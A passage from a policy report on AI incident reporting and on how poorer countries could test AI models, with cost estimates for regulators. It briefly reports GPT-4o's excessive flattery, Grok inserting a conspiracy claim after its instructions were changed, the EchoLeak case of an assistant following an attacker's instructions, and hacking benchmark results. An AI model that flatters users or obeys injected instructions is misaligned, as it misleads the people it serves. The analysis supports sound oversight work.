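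Before an incident enters either database, someone has to notice the harm, recognise that AI was involved, make a record and pass it to someone who reports it. The database must then pick up the report, and the report must fit its definition of an incident. Mengesha and colleagues describe these as six filters. If half of the incidents that reached each filter passed it, only 1.6% would enter the database. Even if 80% passed each one, only about a quarter would.

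Incidents in poorer countries are especially likely to go unrecorded. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes in a country where English isn't the main language. Nobody affected can afford to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the company eventually replaces the model. *Identifying and Investigating Global News Coverage of Critical Events* (2025) cites an older study of US media, which found that a disaster in Africa had to kill 40 times as many people as one in Eastern Europe to get the same coverage. Databases built from news reports will have some of the same bias.

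Incident databases probably also undercount harm that builds up slowly. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examined 1,331 incidents involving children from three public databases. It warns that dependence on a chatbot or gradual persuasion rarely produces a single event to report.

A count of incidents is a poor guide to which model is safer. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which studied 1,901 incidents, linked OpenAI to more of them than any company registered with the US securities regulator except Alphabet, which owns Google. Both companies have a huge number of users and get a lot of press coverage. Suppose a popular model has 500 million users and 100 recorded incidents, while a cheap one has 5 million users and four incidents. The popular model has 25 times as many incidents, but the cheap one has four times as many per user. If journalists cover the cheap model less, the true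 gap per user is larger.

### What developers have to report

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide or use "high-risk" AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. Developers of general-purpose models that the law treats as posing systemic risk must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. But Mengesha and colleagues point out that the law doesn't require officials to combine or publish these reports, and that its definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms that most people would consider serious.

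California's law applies to only a handful of leading developers. They must report catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control of a model, but the law doesn't require them to disclose these incidents to the public. A similar law takes effect in New York in 2027. Neither law would do much about a chatbot that gives ordinary users wrong answers.

Mengesha and colleagues found that, as of May 2026, no other jurisdiction required or even encouraged AI-specific incident reports. India, for instance, has rules on cybersecurity and data protection but no comprehensive AI law. *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (2025) argues that Indian organisations have little incentive to report AI failures, and recommends adding a reporting duty to the country's telecommunications rules.

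A clinic in Uganda that runs a downloaded model on its own computers has no AI-specific duty to tell anyone when the model suggests a wrong dose. The developer can't see the mistake unless the clinic reports it.

### When AI harm is easy to notice

Harm from medicines is noticed fastest when it is quick and unusual and many of the victims see the same doctors. Some AI failures meet these conditions. In May 2025, someone changed the standing instructions of xAI's chatbot Grok, and it began bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. This behavior was hard to mistake for anything ordinary, as was the symptom in The Gambia, where the children stopped producing urine, and Grok's users were all on the same service.

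A less bizarre failure is harder to recognise. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o excessively flattering. A user who receives a compliment may think the model is working well. Ezell and colleagues note that the cause wasn't obvious even to OpenAI, which thought several changes that had each looked beneficial might have combined to produce the flattery.

AI-assisted cyberattacks are fairly easy to spot for now, because the automated tools try many things quickly and leave plenty of traces. In September 2026, Martin wrote that a rise in attacks had not yet appeared. By late November, the NCSC had detected a rise. The NCSC warned that future tools may be stealthier.

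Occasional wrong answers are the closest match to weak antimalarials, because the victims are scattered and each failure has another plausible explanation. Suppose a model suggests a dangerous dose once in 5,000 answers, and 100 clinics each ask it 1,000 questions a year. The model will make about 20 dangerous suggestions a year, but an average clinic will see only one every five years, so even a nurse who catches the error has little reason to suspect a pattern.

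Errors are easier to count with a closed model, because its developer can collect complaints from all 100 clinics, though it may keep the total to itself. If each clinic runs its own copy of an open-weight model, nobody adds up the errors unless the clinics agree to share them.

### Could logs and version numbers replace batch numbers?

A batch number lets investigators connect a sick patient with one production run and recall the rest. Similarly, Ezell and colleagues recommend that incident reports for AI agents state the exact version of the model and of the system around it. They also recommend that developers and the companies that use their models keep logs of what the user asked, what the agent read, its written reasoning and what it did.

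Such records could be more useful than a batch number. Testing a tablet destroys at least part of it, but investigators can run the same version of a model on the same question as often as they like. They may need many attempts, because models answer partly at random. If a dangerous answer appears 3% of the time, investigators need about 100 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it again.

A useful record would have to include the host, the instructions and the settings as well as the model's name and version. Grok's behaviour changed because of its instructions, so a record that named only the model might not have shown the cause. Hosts can also run the same open-weight model differently.

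The logs may also be gone by the time anyone asks for them. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic kept customers' inputs and the model's outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules. Anthropic and OpenAI also let some approved customers choose to have nothing stored. In The Gambia, 71 days passed between the first specialist's warning and WHO's worldwide alert. After a similar delay in an AI case, logs kept for only the default 30 days would be gone unless someone had already asked the company to keep them.

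Short storage periods protect privacy, which matters a lot when the logs contain medical records. A clinic that runs its own model for privacy can still keep logs, but it must pay to store them and protect them from theft, and a clinic with little money may do neither.

Even when a company has good records, outsiders may not see them. Public notices about EchoLeak described what the flaw could do but left out the sensitive details that would show why the assistant followed the attacker's instructions. Ezell and colleagues note that developers have poor incentives to share some of what they learn from their own incidents. The public databases don't contain logs either, because they rely on news reports and voluntary submissions.

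Victims who never used the model have the least evidence of its role. A hospital can examine its own servers after a cyberattack, but the attacker usually has the record that would identify the model. Investigators sometimes recover part of that record, as CrowdStrike evidently did in the Argentine case, since Loui could describe the attacker's instructions. If the attacker used a closed model, its developer may also have logs and can close the account. If he ran an open-weight model on his own computer, he may have the only copy of the record and can delete it, so the model's developer has little reason to fear losing customers over the attack.

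## What would a country need in order to check the safety of AI models?

A country that waits for reports of harm will miss most of what AI models do wrong, so it needs its own way to check them. An office that reads other countries' test results would cost roughly $200,000 a year, and one that also tests models in local languages would cost about $1 million. Testing for dangerous abilities such as hacking would cost about $10 million a year, and developers can refuse to give the testers early access. India and Kenya have announced plans and partnerships, but both were still working on the basic rules in 2026.

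### Which of a medicines regulator's tasks carry over?

| Task for medicines | Counterpart for AI | Main obstacle in a poorer country |
|---|---|---|
| Authorising products | Testing a model before its release | Developers have little reason to give a small market early access |
| Licensing sellers | Registering companies that host or resell models | Customers can use hosts abroad |
| Inspecting factories | Auditing how a developer trains, tests and protects its models | The developer is usually abroad and can say no |
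| Overseeing clinical trials | Overseeing trials of AI in clinics and schools | Ethics committees may know little about AI |
| Testing samples from shops | Testing the service that customers actually buy | Someone has to write realistic local questions |
| Collecting reports of harm | Collecting reports of AI incidents | Victims often don't know that a model was involved |
| Recalling products | Repairing a hosted model or switching it off | Nobody can recall downloaded copies |
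| Punishing sellers | Fines and exclusion from public contracts | A developer with no local office can ignore a fine |

Of the checks used on medicines, sample testing is the best suited to AI models, because anyone can buy access to a hosted model and test its answers. But the results can go out of date overnight if the developer changes the model, whereas a medicine factory's certificate lasts three years in East Africa.

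A regulator can watch for such changes by asking the model the same questions every week. Suppose it asks 600 questions with known answers, and the model normally gets six wrong. A change that triples the error rate would produce about 18 wrong answers, far outside the usual variation of two or three. At 1,000 tokens per question and an assumed price of $5 per million tokens, each weekly check would cost $3.

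A downloaded model stays the same until somebody alters it, so it's easy to identify by its hash, a short code that a computer calculates from the model's files. Any change to the files changes the hash. If the regulator publishes the hash of the version it tested, a clinic can check whether its own copy matches. This check is harder to fool than a code printed on a medicine box, which counterfeiters can copy, because nobody can realistically alter a model's files and keep the same hash. A matching hash doesn't prove the whole system is safe, though, because the clinic may have added bad instructions or left out a filter.

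The number of possible uses is a harder problem. Ten models, five languages and 20 uses make 1,000 combinations, too many for a small office to test properly. The office would do better to test a few risky uses than to declare whole models safe. For example, it could let clinics use a model to draft leaflets that a nurse then reads, but not to suggest doses for children. A shopkeeper who uses the same model to write advertisements wouldn't need approval.

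### Three levels of checking

The costs below are rough estimates for a lower-middle-income country. They assume that employing a qualified person costs $40,000 a year, including an office and equipment. Each level includes the work of the ones before it.

| | Level one: use foreign tests | Level two: add local tests and incident reports | Level three: add tests for dangerous abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
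| Staff | 4 | 20 | 60 |
| Computing | A few spot checks | About 120 million tokens a year | 16 specialised chips and 2,000 long test runs |
| Access to models | The same as any customer | The same, plus details of versions and hosts | Open weights, and closed models before release |
| Legal powers | None needed to publish advice | Power to require incident reports | Power to require access, or agreements with developers |
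| Cost per year | $0.2 million | $1.0 million | $9.5 million |

At **level one**, a country would employ four people for $160,000 and could spend another $40,000 on spot checks, translation and publishing. The staff would follow foreign test reports, explain them in plain language, list which model versions testers had examined, and check whether local sellers offer those versions. Their advice would have little effect unless ministries and other large buyers used it.

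At **level two**, most of the extra money would pay for people. In 2025, an international network of AI institutes tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including Swahili and Telugu, using more than 6,000 translated prompts, or about 600 per language. At that rate, a country that tested ten models in five languages, four times a year, would collect 120,000 answers (600 prompts × 5 languages × 10 models × 4 rounds).

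Generating 120,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each would cost $600 at $5 per million tokens. If checking each answer takes three minutes and local nurses, teachers and lawyers earn $10 an hour, the checking would take 6,000 hours and cost $60,000. Writing 3,000 questions at half an hour each would add $15,000. With $800,000 for 20 staff and about $125,000 for incident records, secure storage and travel, the total comes to $1.0 million.

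A tester who tries to get around a closed model's safeguards may break the seller's terms and lose their account. The office would need the developer's permission, or a law that protects official testers.

**Level three.** Specialists in hacking, biology and machine learning can find work abroad, so this estimate assumes $150,000 a year for each of 40 extra people, or $6 million. UK AISI's most expensive long hacking run cost about $85, so ten attempts at each of 20 tests on ten models would cost 2,000 × $85 = $170,000. Sixteen GPUs, the chips that run large models, would provide 140,160 hours of computing a year (16 × 8,760) and cost about $280,000 at an assumed $2 an hour. Secure premises and outside experts might cost another $2 million. Including level two, the total is about $9.5 million.

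Published budgets suggest that this is near the bottom of the range. Gates and Szakal's *NIST Budget Update* (2026) puts CAISI's funding at $11 million and the government's request for 2027 at $28 million. UK AISI has £66 million a year (about $89 million at the exchange rate used in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*), more than 100 technical staff and priority access to government computing worth over £1.5 billion. The British institute also does research and awards grants, which a smaller country could leave to others.

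The £120 million is extra money Britain promised the institute in October 2026, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). It would pay for the level-three office for about 17 years.

Level two would cost Kenya about 2 cents per resident, and level three about 17 cents. South Africa's medicines regulator spent about 40 cents per resident in 2021–22. Level three would cost Burundi, which has 13 million people, 73 cents per resident, because the total cost doesn't shrink much with the population.

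Most poorer countries should probably stop at level two. A model that can break into a computer network in London can do the same in Nairobi, so a second hacking test adds little if the first was done honestly. But a test in London is unlikely to show whether the model gives sound advice to a mother writing in Hausa.

### How reliance could work

Suppose Kenya's health ministry wants a model for rural clinics and has a foreign report that the model resists hijacking. The ministry would first need to confirm that its supplier offers the same version with similar filters and settings, since results can differ between hosts. Staff could then repeat a few of the attacks on the service the clinics would buy and test the model's medical answers in Swahili. The ministry's approval of a hosted model should lapse when the developer releases a new version, unless a short retest shows no important change.

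Countries in the same region could share most of this work. Kenya and Tanzania could use the same Swahili questions, as East African regulators already inspect medicine factories together. An international body could also vet models for many countries at once, as WHO does for medicines through prequalification, but it would have to update its list far more often than WHO does.

Britain and the United States shared the testing of Kimi K3. Moonshot AI released the model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published their joint results on 23 July, which gave other governments four days' warning before anyone could download the model. A country starting from nothing could hardly have tested it that quickly.

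The assessment covered only hacking. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24% on ExploitBench, a public set of 41 tasks in which models try to exploit flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser. In the simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest US models. These figures could help a country's cybersecurity agency prepare for stronger attacks, but they don't help a health ministry decide whether the model is safe for patients or whether an attacker could hijack it.

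The two institutes called their results preliminary, and the way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests they could run. With one success in ten attempts at the whole network attack, the true success rate could plausibly be from below 1% to about 45%. A country relying on the assessment should treat it as an early warning and look for later tests.

### Whose results would a third country trust?

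A government outside the US and China has reason to doubt both countries' testers. Gates and Szakal, who work for CAISI's parent agency, list "global adoption of American AI" and American dominance over foreign competitors among the aims of its proposed budget increase. China's testers work closely with Chinese companies.

British involvement in the Kimi K3 test helps a little, because a second institute can object if the first distorts the results. Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026) that Britain could be an honest broker because it isn't one of the two AI superpowers. But UK AISI can't legally force a developer to hand over a model. In September 2026, the White House reportedly asked the leading American companies to withhold new models from UK AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. The institute regained access after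 17 days. If Britain can lose access that easily, Kenya probably couldn't rely on keeping it.

A third country can trust results more if it can repeat some of them. UK AISI gives away its testing software, Inspect, which several other national institutes already use. The ten attempts on the simulated network could use up to 1 billion tokens, which would cost $5,000 at $5 per million. The computing is cheap, but a country would also need the simulated network and people who know how to use it. If it repeated a few of the public ExploitBench tasks and got similar results, it would have more reason to trust the other results.

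Agreement between rivals would also be persuasive. If American and Chinese testers both found that a model was easy to hijack, a buyer in Lagos would have little reason to suspect either government of inventing the problem.

### What India, Kenya and others have built

India has plenty of computing power but no working system for checking models. *IndiaAI Mission* (2026), a news report on the government's AI programme, says officials had approved 9.3 million hours of subsidised GPU time for 237 projects by August 2026. The level-three office would need about 1.5% of that. Yet Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026) reports that, as of October, India had still not formally set up its AI Safety Institute, though 13 safety projects were under way. Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur, complained that India had not produced a single AI safety benchmark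 (a standard set of test questions).

India's AI law is also unfinished. EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026) reports that the technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said in October that AI's risks now warranted a law, months after the government had said a general AI law wasn't needed. He had promised a consultation paper within a month of 8 October. Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reports that by 6 December the ministry had delayed it because of those developments. A government that waits for the technology to settle may never publish, because new models will keep arriving.

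Government sources in India told reporters in September that companies already have to report AI safety incidents, according to Business Standard's *No reason for India to slow AI push, focus is on applications* (2026). Mengesha and colleagues found no AI-specific reporting duty in India as of May. The sources may have meant the country's cybersecurity rules, which would cover a hacked AI system but probably not a chatbot that suggests the wrong drug dose.

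Kenya has been more active abroad than at home. It was the only African founding member of the international network of AI institutes. Capital FM's *Kenya to lead African AI safety initiative* (2026) reports that AI safety gained momentum after President William Ruto discussed it with the French president, Emmanuel Macron. But Kimaiyo's *Kenya moves towards AI policy* says the country is still working on its national policy.

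*Kenya Signs Responsible AI Declaration With Anthropic* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that Kenya also signed a declaration with Anthropic on responsible AI and research in September 2026, days after the company named the country in a report on threats. Such an agreement could give Kenyan officials expertise and access that they couldn't otherwise afford. It could also make them reluctant to publish a bad result about their partner's models, so an independent university should repeat any important tests.

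Eswatini, one of Africa's smallest countries, has launched a standards centre. Omelo reports in *Africa seeks control of AI safety as Eswatini launches standards centre* that the centre aims to protect consumers and make African businesses less dependent on outside assessments. Brazil has concentrated on legislation. In December 2024 its Senate passed an AI bill that made the data protection authority responsible for coordinating other regulators. Using an existing authority saves the cost of a new agency, but one that specialises in privacy would still need to hire people who can test models.

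Rethink Priorities' *What Do Increasing AI Capabilities Mean For Global Health and Development?* (2026) warns that countries can adopt the form of good governance without the capacity to carry it out. A safety institute with a director and a website but no testers would be an example. Such an institute could do harm, because buyers might assume somebody had checked the models on sale.

The international network began work in November 2024 with nine countries and the European Union. In late 2025 it dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar institutes in ten countries besides Britain. The network's joint exercises have mainly improved testing methods. They haven't given poorer countries a list of approved models, which would be most useful to a ministry with four staff.

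### Do open models help poorer countries do their own tests?

Testers who have downloaded a model don't need the developer's permission to study it. They can change its safeguards and see what happens, retrain it on local examples, and run the same test next year on the same version. A Brookings essay makes this case for African researchers, who often face scepticism when they ask companies for access. It suggests they specialise in African languages and conditions, because developers might then give them access in return for their expertise.

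The essay also explains why open models may not be enough. In a survey of data scientists on the African platform Zindi, only 1% had a GPU on site. Another 4% paid for cloud GPUs, but most of them could afford no more than $1,000 a month, enough for about two hours a day. The other 95% used ordinary laptops or free services with tight limits. Sub-Saharan African countries also average 87 power cuts a year, and funders prefer AI projects in farming, health and education to safety research.

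The shortage of computing matters less for testing a model's answers than for retraining the model or studying how it works inside. A researcher with a laptop can pay a host a few hundred dollars to run the model through a whole round of language tests. For work that needs GPUs, sharing could reduce the cost. The essay's price works out at about $17 an hour, perhaps because it covers a server with several GPUs. India offers GPUs to its researchers for about 65 rupees, or 70 cents, an hour, according to The Wire. An African scheme with similar subsidies could make safety research much more affordable.

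Two other objections are harder to answer. A company that publishes its weights today may keep its next model closed, as OpenAI did after its early years. Open weights also help criminals, but a poorer country gains little by refusing to study a model that is already public. It could still reasonably ask developers to test future models thoroughly before releasing them.

### Which levers would work?

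**Public purchasing rules** are the easiest place to start. A government can refuse to buy untested models without passing a law that binds foreign companies, and a large contract gives a developer a reason to cooperate. The government could also require suppliers to announce changes in advance. Pravin Kaushal, an Indian entrepreneur writing in The Wire, wants suppliers to publish how often their safety filters block legitimate requests. That would help hospitals, because a filter meant to stop biological weapons may also block a question about an infection. He also wants contracts to bar suppliers from changing how long they keep customers' data.

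Government purchasing rules don't apply to private buyers, but those buyers can copy the government's choices. The government could also accredit universities or firms to do the tests. Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose a similar system for Britain, in which the national accreditation service would certify private testers.

**Duties on hosts and deployers** would cover more of the private market. The law could require a host to state which version it runs, keep logs for a set time and warn customers before changing the model. It could require a hospital or bank that deploys the model to report serious failures. Local companies and cloud providers with local offices would probably comply, but customers could still buy from a host abroad. The duties should be light for small clinics, because a nurse who has to fill in a long form may not report an error.

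**Liability** makes somebody pay for harm after it happens. In the buyer's formula, it raises *s*, the share of the loss the buyer bears, so the buyer has more reason to choose a safer model. But a victim has to show that a model caused the harm, which is often impossible with fraud or a cyberattack. A Kenyan court may also struggle to collect money from a developer in California or Hangzhou, leaving the local clinic to pay for a fault it couldn't have found. Liability would therefore work best for companies that choose and customise a model for others, since they can test it and have assets to lose.

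**Subsidised access** to safer models helps buyers who can't afford the safety premium. In the opening example, a safer model cost a small firm $100 more a year and prevented $150 of expected harm, but the firm would pay only $30 extra. A $70 subsidy would cover the rest. If convincing tests made the firm willing to pay $75 extra, the subsidy could fall to $25. For 10,000 such firms, that would save the government $450,000 a year, more than twice the cost of the level-one office.

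Subsidies make less sense for heavy users, because a very cheap model can save them more money than a safer one would.

Bans can work against a hosted service, because a government can block its website and payments to it. They work poorly against a downloaded model, because criminals would keep their copies even if honest hospitals deleted theirs. A ban on "uncensored" versions could still be worthwhile, since it would stop ordinary companies from building products on them and few honest customers would lose anything.

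### When strict checks take away affordable AI

A strict safety rule could do a country more harm than the unsafe models it keeps out. Suppose 1,000 rural clinics use a cheap model that helps each clinic catch ten serious mistakes a year but causes one. Together, the clinics avoid a net 9,000 mistakes a year. An approved model catches as many mistakes and causes only one every two years at each clinic, but just 200 clinics can afford it. If the government bans the cheap model and the other 800 clinics stop using AI, the net number of mistakes avoided falls to 1,900 a year. At least 948 clinics would have to switch to the approved model for the ban to do more good than harm.

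But if the cheap model catches 10 mistakes and causes 12, banning it helps patients even if no clinic switches to a safer one. To find out whether a ban would help in this way, a regulator needs to test the model in real clinics and measure how well the nurses do without AI, because a foreign certificate doesn't provide either figure.

Strict rules could also come from abroad. Kaushal worries that certification schemes designed in Washington and Sacramento will decide what a hospital in Kochi may buy. The Hindustan Times opinion article *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026) likewise argues that if India waits, others will define AI safety for the developing world. An American standard might require expensive protection against misuse by weapons makers while ignoring errors in Malayalam, the main language of Kochi's patients. The hospital would then pay a safety premium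 for a model that might be no safer for its patients.

A small regulator can avoid the worst of this by setting separate rules for each use of a model. It could let clinics keep a cheap model for translation and record-keeping while it tests the model's medical advice, and require a nurse to approve any dose in the meantime. If the advice failed the test, clinics would have to stop using the model only for that purpose. The regulator could then spend its subsidies on a safer model for the clinics that need medical advice most.
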